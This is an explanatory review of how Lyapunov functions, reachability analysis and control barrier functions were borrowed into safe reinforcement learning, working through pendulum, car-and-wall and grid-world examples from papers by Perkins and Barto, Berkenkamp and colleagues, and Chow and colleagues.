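# Lyapunov and Reachability Methods in Learning-Based Control: How They Were Borrowed and Who Used Them

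## What do Lyapunov functions and reachable sets tell a learning controller?

Control theory studies how to steer systems that change over time, such as an aircraft, a robot arm or a power grid. Much of it consists of proving how a system will behave. The designer of an autopilot, for example, wants to know before the aircraft flies that it will settle at its assigned height without hitting the ground. Control theorists have two families of tools for this. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state the system can be in, chosen so that the number never rises as the system runs. This implies that the system stays near its target or returns to it. Reachability analysis starts from an outcome that must not happen and finds every state from which no controller can prevent it.

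Reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning, addresses similar problems by having a program try actions, receive a numerical reward after each one, and shift towards the actions that brought higher rewards. It needs little prior knowledge of the system, but on its own it provides no guarantees about what the program will do next. From about 2000, researchers who knew both fields brought Lyapunov functions and reachable sets into reinforcement learning, and the combination is now called learning-based control. Since 2016 it has had its own sessions at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, a leading meeting of control theorists. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results of those sessions.

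### States, controls and rewards

The state x is a list of numbers that describes the system now and suffices to predict how it will go on. For a car on a straight road it could be position and speed. The control u is what the controller chooses at each moment, for instance how hard to brake. The disturbance d is what the world adds and the controller does not choose: wind, a worn motor, another driver. One formula ties them together, with k counting time steps:

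x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k)

In *The Safety Filter*, a review of robot safety methods, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) also include model errors in the disturbance d. They observe that any recorded history will then fit some choice of f and some range of disturbances. So the equation itself is never wrong, but the limit the designer assumes for d can be, and every guarantee that follows depends on that limit.

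A policy π is a rule that maps each state to an action, u = π(x). It may be a line of algebra or a large neural network. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that collects the most reward r over time, usually with later rewards counting for less by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step. The value function J(x) is the largest total that any policy can collect from state x, and it obeys a recursion that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

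J(x) = max_u [ r(x, u) + γ J(x′) ]

Here x′ is the next state, and if transitions are random, J(x′) is averaged over the possible next states. A state's value is the highest sum any action can give of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Most of reinforcement learning builds on algorithms that start from a wrong guess for J and correct it step by step from observed transitions, without a formula for f.

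Because J adds up rewards, frequent small gains can outweigh a rare disaster. Suppose a shortcut gains 2 points per trip but leads to a crash, which loses 100 points, once in a hundred trips. Crashes lose 1 point per trip on average, so the policy that takes the shortcut still scores higher. One can raise the penalty or put a separate limit on the expected safety cost, which turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process, but an average within the limit still allows individual disasters. In their table of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the built-in guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic". The risk is greater during learning. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) point out that early performance is often poor and that exploratory actions, which the method needs, can worsen the behaviour of an agent that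 already performs well.

### Harmless now, fatal later

A controller that checks every action against the rules can still fail, because an action that breaks no rule now may make a later failure unavoidable. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, call this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control and illustrate it with a car approaching a traffic jam.

A car travels towards a wall at 20 m/s (about 72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), here 20²/(2·5) = 40 m. The driver can still stop in time at 41 m from the wall, but at 39 m it is already too late, although the car hasn't hit anything yet. Even under full braking, it will hit the wall about 3.4 seconds later at about 3 m/s.

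Suppose a car is heading toward a wall at 20 m/s, and its controller acts ten times a second, rejecting only actions that would hit the wall before the next decision. The car covers 2 m between decisions, so the controller allows it to hold speed until the wall is about 2 m away. Even if it then brakes, the car hits the wall at more than 19 m/s. The delay between decision and impact is also a problem for a learner penalized only on impact, because the penalty arrives dozens of decisions after the one that mattered. Both need a function of the current state that already contains the relevant information about the future.

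### A number that can only fall

A Lyapunov function L(x) is used to determine whether a system settles down. It is non-negative, equals zero at the target, and never increases under the chosen policy. Perkins and Barto compare it to the energy of a rolling ball. Because friction drains that energy, one can predict that the ball will stop without knowing where.

A one-line system shows how the proof works. Let

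x_{k+1} = 1.5 x_k + u_k, with u between −1 and 1.

Without control, the state grows by half at every step. Suppose the policy is u = −x, cut off at ±1, and let L(x) = x². Where |x| ≤ 1, the next state is 0.5x, so L drops to a quarter of its value. Where 1 < |x| < 2, the control is at its limit and the next state has size 1.5|x| − 1, which is smaller than |x| exactly when |x| < 2. So L falls from every nonzero state with |x| < 2, which proves that every path starting in that interval converges to zero. For example, a state that starts at 1.6 goes to 1.4, then 1.1, then 0.65, and on towards zero. The proof doesn't require computing this path or any other, because it only checks one step from each state. The next state is also in the interval, so the same check applies to it and to every state after it.

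At exactly 2 the control only just holds the state in place, and beyond 2 the state runs away. The interval |x| < 2 is the region of attraction, the set of states from which the system is sure to return to its target. A disturbance weakens this guarantee by an amount one can calculate. If a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction is added at every step, a state that starts near zero stays within 0.2 of it but need not come to rest. Schoellig and colleagues set out the general version, called input-to-state stability, which lets L rise by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance.

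A learner can be allowed to choose any action that shrinks |x| by at least a tenth. At x = 1, this permits any control from −1 to −0.6, and the learner can choose among them according to its reward, which might favor saving fuel. From any start up to 1.6, |x| is then below 0.1 within 27 steps, whichever permitted actions the learner takes. Perkins and Barto prove a general theorem of this kind. If every permitted action either brings the system into a target region or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ, then the system reaches the target within L/Δ steps, rounded up, where L is taken at the starting state. This holds however the agent chooses among permitted actions, because L is positive outside the target and cannot fall by Δ more often than that.

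The drawback is that someone has to find L, and the theorem doesn't say how. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a suitable function may be hard to find and that the restriction may rule out better behaviour. They add that for systems with infinitely many states, questions such as "does it ever leave this region?" are undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer all of them. A valid Lyapunov function answers the question for one system, but if none is found, the question stays open.

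### The states that are already lost

Determining whether the car ever touches the wall requires different sets. The failure set contains the states that must never occur, here those in which the car has hit the wall. A safety margin ℓ(x) is negative inside the failure set and non-negative outside it; for the car, it can be the distance p to the wall. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the controller can no longer prevent entry into the failure set, such as (39 m, 20 m/s). The safe set contains the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever under any allowed disturbance.

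Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain the idea with two aircraft in cruise. US rules require five miles of horizontal separation, so the failure set consists of all positions closer than that. Their calculation treats one aircraft as the control and the other as the disturbance, and sets them against each other as players in a game. The second player even gets to respond at each instant to what the first has just done. This is not because the other pilot is hostile. If the first aircraft can keep its distance against the worst conceivable manoeuvre, it can keep it against all the others. (Bansal and colleagues reserve the word "set" for states that lead to failure at one exact time and speak of a "tube" when failure may come at any time up to then. Safety is about the tube, though the shorter name commonly covers both.)

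The result of the game is the safety value V(x), the smallest margin that the system will meet in the future under the best control and the worst disturbance:

V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest ℓ(x_k) for k = 0, 1, 2, …

A state is safe if V is zero or more and lies in the backward reachable set if V is negative. Finding V generally means solving a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, but for the car it can be found by hand. The best control is full braking, so V = p − v²/10. At 41 m V is 1, and at 39 m it is −1, although the margin ℓ is still 39. If wet patches can take up to 1 m/s² off the braking, V becomes p − v²/8 and the stopping distance grows to 50 m. A car 45 m from the wall is then safe on a dry road but cannot be guaranteed to stop in time on one that may be wet. If the road is icier than the designer allowed for, the car can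 crash even when V is positive. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) point out in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that generous bounds on the disturbance shrink the region in which a learner may experiment, while tight bounds may turn out false.

J adds up reward over time, whereas V records the worst moment, so no amount of reward elsewhere can offset a negative value. V also identifies the largest safe set, which is useful because small safe sets are easy to find but may allow a robot to do very little. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot standing still in a room where nothing else moves is perfectly safe but does nothing.

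### Barrier functions

Computing the largest safe set is often too expensive, and engineers then settle for a smaller one that they can write down. A control barrier function h(x) is non-negative exactly on a chosen safe set, and the controller must limit how fast h decreases. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state the condition for continuous time:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

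where α is any increasing function that is zero at zero. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, near the edge only slowly, and at the edge itself not at all. If at every state in the set some control satisfies this, a controller that always picks such a control never leaves the set.

For the car, let h = p − v²/10, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, and let α(h) be h per second. The condition on the acceleration u, which lies between −5 and 5 m/s², is then u ≤ 5(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s and 80 m from the wall, the controller may choose any acceleration in this range. At 60 m it may let the car coast but not speed up. At 50 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 40 m it must brake fully. A safety filter is a layer that lets any controller act freely and overrides it only when safety would otherwise be lost. A simpler filter could use V alone, which would mean not interfering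 until 40 m and then braking fully at once. That leaves the controller more freedom, but *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that this switching can make the motion jerky when the underlying controller keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set.

Ames and colleagues argue that using −h as a Lyapunov function would be far too strict. A Lyapunov function must not rise anywhere, so h could never fall, and the car would have to brake fully at every distance, even a kilometre from the wall. The barrier condition applies this requirement only at the edge of the safe set.

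Wang and colleagues use the word certificate for functions such as V and h, whose properties, once checked, prove that a system is safe. The term also fits Lyapunov functions, which do the same for stability. Both kinds of function replace a condition on all possible futures with a condition on single states. Wang and colleagues warn that calling a function a certificate does not imply an efficient way to verify the condition. Checking it at every state is hard when a system has a hundred state variables, because there are so many states.

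### Stability and safety

A system is stable if it returns to a target and safe if it never enters a certain region. Ames and colleagues recall that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness for programs in 1977. Safety requires that bad things never happen, while liveness, which includes stability, requires that good things eventually happen.

Stability and safety do not imply each other. An autopilot may bring an aircraft back to 1,000 m after any disturbance but fly it into a hillside on the way. In the running example of Wang and colleagues, a small vehicle on a race track must stay between the boundaries and keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s. Because it must keep moving, it never settles at one point, but it can stay safe indefinitely. (Its safe set shrinks away from the edges of the track as speed rises, for the same reason as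 with the car and the wall.) Hsu and colleagues note that a region of attraction is also a safe set if the system never leaves the region and the region does not touch the failure set. Much of the early work on safe learning relied on this, proving stability and inferring safety from it.

### What counts as borrowing

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published his method in an 1892 thesis on the stability of motion. In the early 1950s Rufus Isaacs, at the RAND Corporation, developed the theory of differential games, in which two opponents continuously steer the same system, with pursuit and evasion as the standard case. Claire Tomlin and her colleagues and students later turned such games into a practical method for computing reachable sets. Bansal and colleagues, her group at Berkeley, list automatic landing and aerial refuelling among the applications.

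Control theorists have sometimes reinvented old ideas rather than borrowed them. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a suitably smooth set exactly when h, a function that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary, does not decrease on the boundary. According to Ames and colleagues, others rediscovered the result independently around 1970, and the inventors of barrier certificates, an ancestor of the control barrier function, seem to have done so again in the 2000s. Hsu and colleagues complain that "occasional reinvention of existing ideas" still occurs between neighbouring schools of safe control.

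Borrowing is deliberate when the borrowers cite the source, keep the conditions under which the theorem holds, and state what they have changed. Perkins and Barto do all three. They name Lyapunov's method and its later extensions to discrete time and random systems, then explain that they must extend it again because the loop now contains a learning agent, which they treat as a black box. Two years earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000) had proposed combining reinforcement learning with "Lyapunov-based control", which they introduced as a technique from control theory. Fisac and colleagues cite both the Lyapunov work and the game-theoretic work, and say which part of their own work they believe is new.

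The middle requirement, keeping the conditions, is the easiest to fail. Nagumo's theorem requires the slope of h to be nonzero on the boundary of the safe set. Let h = x³, so that the safe set is x ≥ 0, and let x fall at a constant rate of 1. At the boundary, h changes at the rate −3x² = 0, so the test "h does not decrease" passes, but the state still leaves the safe set. Ames and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier paper by members of the same group relied on this condition in its proof without stating it.

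With this definition we can test the claim that reinforcement learning researchers borrowed these methods from control theory rather than rediscovering them, and that alignment researchers nevertheless rarely used them. Alignment research here means work whose stated aim is that advanced AI systems pursue what people intend, not work on safe robotics or safe control. We can check the first half of the claim paper by paper, using citations and theorem statements. The second half is harder to check because some work straddles alignment and control. Bajcsy and Fisac, for example, apply control theory's notion of safety to chatbots, in explicit opposition to what they describe as the predominant approach of tuning a model's outputs to match human examples or feedback. To find out whether such papers are exceptions or the start of a trend, we would have to count them and read what the alignment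 papers cite.

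## How have Lyapunov functions been used to keep reinforcement learning safe?

A Lyapunov function makes it possible to establish a claim about a system's whole future by checking one step at a time. Perkins and Barto (2002) used this to decide which controllers a learner may switch between. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, used it to decide where a learner with an imperfect model may experiment. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used it to divide a fixed allowance of harm among the steps of an episode. Both later groups cite Perkins and Barto and object to how much the older method requires before learning can start. Their own methods also have requirements of this kind, though different ones.

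### Controllers that are safe in any order

The main example of Perkins and Barto is a pendulum that has to swing up and balance on its end. Its state consists of the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. In units where mass, length and gravity all equal 1, ω changes at the rate

dω/dt = sin θ + u, with the motor's torque u between −0.225 and 0.225.

Gravity exerts a torque of 1 on the pendulum when it is horizontal. The motor is less than a quarter as strong, so it can't lift the weight directly and has to rock the pendulum back and forth. The learner's task is to get the pendulum to the top as fast as possible.

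The pendulum's energy is E = 1 + cos θ + ω²/2, which is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright. The equation of motion gives dE/dt = ωu, so the energy rises whenever the motor pushes in the direction the pendulum is moving. Once E reaches 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum slows as it coasts towards the top. This makes L = 2 − E a natural Lyapunov function, with the states of energy 2 as the target.

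The theorem from the previous section requires every action to lower L by at least a fixed amount Δ. A controller that always pushes with full torque in the direction of motion almost does this, but it can fail near the angles where the motor's torque just balances gravity. A pendulum nearly at rest there can linger, gaining almost no energy because the gain is proportional to speed. Perkins and Barto therefore halve the torque around those angles. They prove that the modified controller raises the energy by at least some Δ whenever it runs for one second from any state, and that a version with half the torque does too.

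The learner picks one of these two controllers every second. However well or badly it picks, the pendulum goes from hanging at rest to the target energy within 2/Δ seconds, rounded up. Because the energy never exceeds 2, the pendulum never turns faster than 2 radians per second, its speed at the bottom when all of that energy is kinetic. Perkins and Barto count this as a safety property, since a real machine could break if the learner kept adding energy to it.

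To see how much the restriction helped, they compared four learners, each with less built-in knowledge than the last. All four used Sarsa, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run cost of each action in each state, and took a random action one time in ten while learning. They ran each learner 25 times for 20,000 learning trials, and followed every learning trial with a test trial without random actions. The simulation cut off any trial after 900 steps, about fifty times as long as the task needs.

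| What the learner could choose from | First ten test trials that reached the top | Mean time, first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two energy-raising controllers only | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Those two, plus constant full torque either way | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant torque only, with the motor off at energy 2 | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
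| Constant torque, plus a balancing controller for use near the top | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

The learner in the second row had the same safe controllers as the one in the first, but it was not required to use them. It could push steadily in one direction, which sends the pendulum round a cycle that never reaches energy 2. Its learning trials were certain to succeed eventually, because random exploration kept making it try the energy-raising controllers. Perkins and Barto's second theorem covers this case. If there is always some minimum chance of a drop in L, and L has an upper limit, the system reaches the target with probability one. The test trials had no such guarantee, and some of them timed out.

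After 20,000 trials, the restricted learner took 21.0 seconds without exploration, about 12 per cent longer than the 18.7 seconds of the freest learner, which had the least prior knowledge. The pendulum is briefly slow each time it reverses, and pushing along with its motion then adds little energy. Braking hard to turn it round quickly is faster in the long run, but it briefly lowers the energy, which the restriction forbids. In the last 1,000 learning trials, which still included random actions, the restricted learner was faster, at 21.2 seconds against 22.3.

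A simulated three-joint robot arm showed the same pattern with larger numbers. Here L came from a textbook controller that always lowers it. The learner could use other controllers, but the textbook controller took over wherever they would not lower L fast enough, much as a safety filter would. In the final test trials, the restricted learner's average cost was 320, against 284 for an unrestricted one. The worst test trial had a cost of 2,412 with the restriction and 244,510 without it.

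The guarantee can also become uninformative. Perkins and Barto repeated the pendulum task with random shocks to its position, drawn from a normal distribution and therefore unbounded. No controller can keep the pendulum upright forever against such shocks, and under any controller they eventually bring it upright, so a guarantee that it reaches the upright region with probability one doesn't distinguish a good controller from a useless one. The energy-based design still helped early on. In the first 999-second test trial, the pendulum was away from upright for 468 seconds on average, compared with 922 for a learner using plain torques. By the last hundred tests the figures were 193 and 203, a difference Perkins and Barto call borderline statistically significant.

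All of this happened in simulation, with known equations of motion. Perkins and Barto concede that anyone with the equations can train the learner in simulation, where its failures harm nobody. Their method matters most for systems whose equations are partly unknown, but for those they could only conjecture that if one function is a Lyapunov function for a whole class of systems, the same construction would protect a learner that doesn't know which system in the class it faces.

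### A safe region that grows with the data

Berkenkamp and colleagues note that methods that switch between known safe policies leave it unclear how to find those policies in the first place. To address this, their learner starts with one modest policy and a rough model, then expands the region in which it is provably safe.

The true dynamics f(x, u) are modeled as a known model plus an unknown error. The error is a fixed function, so the system is deterministic, but measurements of it are noisy. A Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to the data, estimates f. For each state and control, it gives a prediction μ(x, u) and a standard deviation σ(x, u), which is small near points already measured and large far from them.

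The safety proof needs four assumptions:

- The dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple, and the method has to know a bound on that multiple.
- The statistical model is well calibrated. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within β·σ(x, u) of the prediction for every state, every control and every stage of learning at once, where β is a suitable scaling factor.
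- Somebody has supplied a Lyapunov function L.
- Some starting policy already stabilises the system in a small neighbourhood of the target.

A learner can extend its safe region without risk only if there is a limit on how abruptly the system's behavior can change between neighboring states. Without that limit, the learner could not use data from the states it has visited to infer anything about the states next to them.

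The exact next state is uncertain, so the decrease condition has to allow for the worst case. Berkenkamp and colleagues also check it only on a grid of states, because nobody can check infinitely many. If no state is further than τ from a grid point, the condition at each grid point is

L(μ(x, u)) + K_L·β·σ(x, u) < L(x) − K·τ, with u = π(x).

K_L limits how fast L changes, so the left side is the highest value that L could plausibly take at the next step. K combines the limits on how fast L, the dynamics and the policy change, and K·τ accounts for the states between grid points. If the condition holds at every grid point with L(x) ≤ c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the whole set of states with L(x) ≤ c lies in the region of attraction.

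The one-line system from the previous section illustrates this. Its dynamics are x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k + u_k, the policy is u = −x cut off at ±1, and the true region of attraction is |x| < 2. If L = |x|, chosen to keep the arithmetic short, and the prediction may be off by up to e, then beyond |x| = 1 the condition without the grid is 1.5|x| − 1 + e < |x|, or |x| < 2(1 − e). With e = 0.2 the learner can certify states up to 1.6. Once more data have reduced e to 0.05, it can certify states up to 1.9. A grid with τ = 0.01 requires a further margin of 0.04 in the condition, which lowers the limit to 1.82. Very close to zero the condition fails whatever the data, because the step towards the target is smaller than the uncertainty, so the guarantee there has to come from the starting policy.

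To collect data, the learner picks the state and control about which the model is most uncertain, among those whose next state is sure to stay within the certified region. It then drives the system to that state, falling back on the current policy if it gets too near the region's edge. This is more permissive than Perkins and Barto's rule because an exploratory action may raise L, as long as the policy can recover from the next state.

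Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the entire learning process, the certified region never extends beyond the true one and no exploratory action leaves it. They also prove that after finitely many measurements the learner explores at least as much as an idealised learner that knows the next value of L to within a small error. The proofs also assume a known bound on how irregular the model error is, measurements of the full state, and noise without heavy tails. The guarantee depends on the chosen L as well. If its level sets fit the true region badly, the learner certifies only the largest level set that fits inside.

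In practice the algorithm repeats four steps. It improves a neural-network policy for performance, with a penalty wherever L might not decrease, and then finds the largest c for which every grid point passes the test. Next it takes a measurement at an informative safe point and updates the model. If an update shrinks the region, the learner can return to the previous policy, which is still certified.

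Candidates for L are easier to find than they were in 2002. If a task assigns a positive cost to every state except the target, the total future cost under a policy falls at each step by exactly the cost just incurred. The value function that reinforcement learning already computes is therefore a candidate Lyapunov function.

The test again used a simulated pendulum, but this time it started near upright and had to stay there, with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The learner's initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the first policy pushed too weakly and had a small region of attraction. After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger and lay inside the true region of attraction, control was far better, and the pendulum had never fallen.

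That result does not fully have the theorem's guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical value of β too cautious and fixed it at 2, so the bound is likely to hold at any single state but not necessarily at all states at once. If the error is normally distributed, two standard deviations cover about 95 per cent of cases at one state. They acknowledge this limitation, and also the number of grid points that must be checked. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 checks, and a three-joint arm with six state variables needs a trillion. Later work on neural Lyapunov functions also ran into the difficulty of checking.

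Planning ahead is one way to avoid the grid. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), the controller plans a short sequence of actions at every step and uses a similar statistical model to predict a range that contains the resulting path with high probability. It accepts only plans that keep this whole range within the safety constraints and end in a set known to be safe, so a safe way to continue exists at every step. Koller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole.

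### A budget for the whole episode

Chow and colleagues have a different idea of safety. In many tasks some harm is unavoidable or tolerable, and the designer wants to limit its total. The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a starting state x₀, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, together with a safety cost c(x) ≥ 0 for each state and a budget b. Let C_π(x) be the expected total safety cost from state x to the end of the episode under policy π. The task is to find the policy with the most expected reward among those with

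C_π(x₀) ≤ b.

If the cost is 1 in every hazardous state and 0 elsewhere, the budget limits the average number of steps the system spends in those states. To limit the probability of ever entering the failure set, one can add a yes-or-no variable to the state that records whether the system has already entered it, and assign a cost of 1 only to the first entry. The expected total cost is then the probability of failure, so a budget of 0.3 allows failure in up to three episodes out of ten on average.

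The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method. It subtracts λ times the safety cost from the reward, where λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty, and adjusts both the policy and λ. λ rises when the policy exceeds its safety-cost limit and falls when the policy is below it. In a finite problem where some policy stays strictly within the limit, there is a λ at which the constrained optimum also solves the penalised problem. The method is simple and works with almost any learning algorithm.

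The Lagrangian method is weak before λ settles. While λ is too low, the learner runs policies that exceed the budget, which matters if those runs happen on a real robot. If λ starts too high, the learner becomes too cautious, and Chow and colleagues add that adjusting the policy and λ together can be numerically unstable. They could have avoided λ by giving each step its own limit, such as the budget b divided by the length of the longest possible episode, but that is much stricter than the original budget because a step that needs more can't use what other steps left over.

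Their alternative is a function L that is zero at the end of the episode and satisfies two conditions:

L(x) ≥ c(x) + E_π[L(x′)] at every other state, and L(x₀) ≤ b.

E_π[L(x′)] is the average of L over the next state when π chooses the action. At each state, L must be at least the cost there plus this average. The same condition holds at every later state until the episode ends and no further cost is incurred, so L is an upper bound on the expected total cost from each state onward. The expected total cost of the episode is therefore at most L(x₀), which is at most b. This turns the limit on the whole episode into a condition at each state, which the learner can check when it picks an action.

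This function only has to fall on average, by at least the cost incurred, whereas a pendulum's L must fall in every episode. Perkins and Barto had listed a condition of this type, that L must not rise in expectation, as a topic for future work.

Finding L requires a safe baseline policy π₀, one that already keeps within the budget. Its own expected cost C_π₀(x) satisfies both conditions. But if L were equal to it, a new policy could never choose an action riskier than the baseline's, and any unused budget would be wasted. So Chow and colleagues add a slack ε(x) ≥ 0 to the cost of each state and let L(x) be the expected total of c + ε under the baseline. The condition on a new policy π then reduces to

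E_π[L(x′)] ≤ E_π₀[L(x′)] + ε(x).

At each state the new policy may be riskier than the baseline by at most the slack.

Suppose the budget is 0.3, the baseline's expected cost is 0.1 and its episodes last 10 steps on average. Splitting the unused 0.2 equally gives each step a slack of 0.02, so the allowance L at the start is 0.1 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.3, exactly the budget. Now take a state where the baseline's action leads to an average L of 0.15 and a shortcut leads to 0.25. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability p raises the average by 0.1p, which must not exceed 0.02, so it can take the shortcut at most one time in five. Detours also use up the allowance, because L includes 0.02 for each step the baseline would still need.

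The slack need not be equal everywhere. The more slack there is, the more policies qualify, so Chow and colleagues choose ε with a linear programme, an optimisation in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums:

maximise Σ ε(x), subject to Σ N(x)·ε(x) ≤ b − C_π₀(x₀) and ε(x) ≥ 0,

where N(x) is the expected number of visits to x under the baseline. The solution is lopsided. Slack is cheapest where the baseline seldom goes, so all of it lands on the least-visited state. If the baseline passes through that state once in twenty episodes, ε is 0.2/0.05 = 4 there and zero everywhere else. The versions with neural networks use the constant slack instead.

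The budget holds whatever the slack, but the best policy may lie outside the permitted set. Two theorems deal with this. Chow and colleagues define a larger slack,

ε*(x) = 2·T·c_max·D(x),

where T is the longest possible episode, c_max the highest cost of a step, and D(x) the share of probability on which the baseline and the optimal policy choose different actions at x. They prove that if the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy, the function L built from ε* respects the budget and permits an optimal policy. The second theorem adds that ordinary dynamic programming, which works out values backwards from later states to earlier ones, then finds that policy if it considers only permitted choices.

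"Close enough" is very close. One part of the assumption requires

D(x) ≤ (b − C_π₀(x₀)) / (2·T²·c_max)

at every state. In the example, with episodes of at most 10 steps and a highest cost of 1, that is 0.2/200, or one part in a thousand. In the grid world that Chow and colleagues use for their experiments, with 200 steps and a budget of 5, it is at most one part in 16,000, even for a baseline that never incurs any cost. They acknowledge that the assumption is hard to verify, since that takes a good estimate of the distance to a policy nobody has found yet. Their theorems show that the method can reach the optimum from nearby but promise nothing about a poor start.

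The practical algorithm, which Chow and colleagues call safe policy iteration, repeatedly computes L from the current baseline, improves the policy within the permitted set, and makes the result the new baseline. They prove that no round exceeds the budget or lowers the reward. They do not prove that the algorithm ends at the optimum, though they report that it often came near.

### The grid world, and the rival methods

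The test bed is a 25-by-25 grid. An agent travels to a goal, receiving a reward of −1 for each move and 1,000 on arrival. One move in twenty goes in a random direction. Entering an obstacle adds 1 to the safety cost, and the usual limit is 5, so "safe" here means passing through at most five obstacles on average.

When the algorithms were given the transition probabilities, safe policy iteration stayed within the budget at every obstacle density and earned good rewards. The related safe value iteration also stayed within the budget, but numerical instability reduced its rewards as obstacles increased. Conservative methods that substituted stricter limits stayed within the budget too, but barely improved on the baseline. The Lagrangian method came close to the best reward in most settings, but began to exceed the budget as obstacle density increased.

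Chow and colleagues next withheld the probabilities and trained neural networks from experience, using either the agent's position or an image of the map as input. The Lyapunov versions earned rewards similar to those of unconstrained learners in some cases, and once they had found a policy within the budget, every later policy stayed within it. The Lagrangian learners often earned less and exceeded the budget more often during training. Chow and colleagues started these runs from a randomised policy to make the task harder, so the learners had no safe baseline at first, and the guarantee could not cover the period before they found one.

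This version still needed a finite list of actions, whereas a robot's motors accept any value in a range. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, removed that limit in two ways. One adjusts the parameters of the policy network after each update, so that the Lyapunov condition holds approximately, on average over the sampled states. The other adds a layer to the network that corrects every action before the robot carries it out. If the network proposes a and the baseline would choose a₀, the layer outputs

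a − λg, where λ is the larger of 0 and [g·(a − a₀) − ε] / (g·g).

Here g is the rate at which the expected allowance rises as the action changes, and λ is just large enough to bring the action back to the permitted limit. With g = 0.1, ε = 0.02, a₀ = 0 and a proposed action of 0.5, λ is 3 and the robot executes 0.2. It would execute a proposed action of 0.1 unchanged.

Chow and colleagues tested both variants on four simulated tasks. A two-legged runner had to stay below a speed limit, a point robot had to run in a circle without leaving a permitted strip, and a point robot and a four-legged robot each had to collect objects while avoiding bombs. The comparison included two common unconstrained algorithms, DDPG, which can reuse old data, and PPO, which learns from fresh data, along with Lagrangian versions of both. It also included constrained policy optimization, a method Joshua Achiam and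 colleagues published in 2017, but Chow and colleagues did not run the original. They used the first Lyapunov variant combined with PPO, which they show to be nearly equivalent.

The unconstrained learners exceeded the safety limits. The Lyapunov learners soon brought their safety cost below the limits and kept it there, while the Lagrangian learners' cost fluctuated around the limits. Correcting actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than correcting parameters.

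Navigation was a harder test, in which a simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal it couldn't see while keeping the total energy of its collisions below a limit. The Lyapunov learners reached the goal within the limit more often than the other algorithms, and they kept this lead in a larger building with more distant goals. But all the algorithms, including the Lyapunov ones, finished training with average totals above the limit. Chow and colleagues blame errors in the neural networks, randomness in the task and a limit that they now think was too strict. They then put one of the trained policies on a real Fetch robot, which drove 500 metres through an office, avoided people and furniture, and sometimes stood still when it found no clear path. It also wobbled, which it had never done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped.

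The evidence against Lagrangian methods calls for some caution, because Chow and colleagues ran the comparisons themselves in both papers and aimed to establish an alternative. They did search for good initial Lagrange multipliers, which makes the comparison fairer. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, repeat the criticism that Lagrangian methods violate constraints during training, but they too propose a competing method, which builds on Chow's. Regardless of these experiments, a Lagrange multiplier that is still being adjusted cannot guarantee that the current policy satisfies the constraints.

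### What each method needs, and what it gives

| Method | Needed before learning starts | Guarantee | Where it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins and Barto (2002) | Equations of motion, a Lyapunov function, and controllers that all lower it | Certain arrival at the target within a known time, for any learning algorithm | Wrong equations; random shocks without a limit |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) | Rough model, limits on how fast things change, calibrated uncertainty, a Lyapunov function, and a policy that works near the target | With probability 1 − δ, the system never leaves the region of attraction during learning | Uncalibrated model; more than a few state variables |
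| Chow and colleagues (2018) | A policy within the budget, and transition probabilities for the exact version | Expected safety cost within the budget at every round | Neural networks in place of exact values |
| Chow and colleagues (2019) | A policy within the budget | Approximately the same, for continuous actions | Errors in the networks and in the linear approximation |

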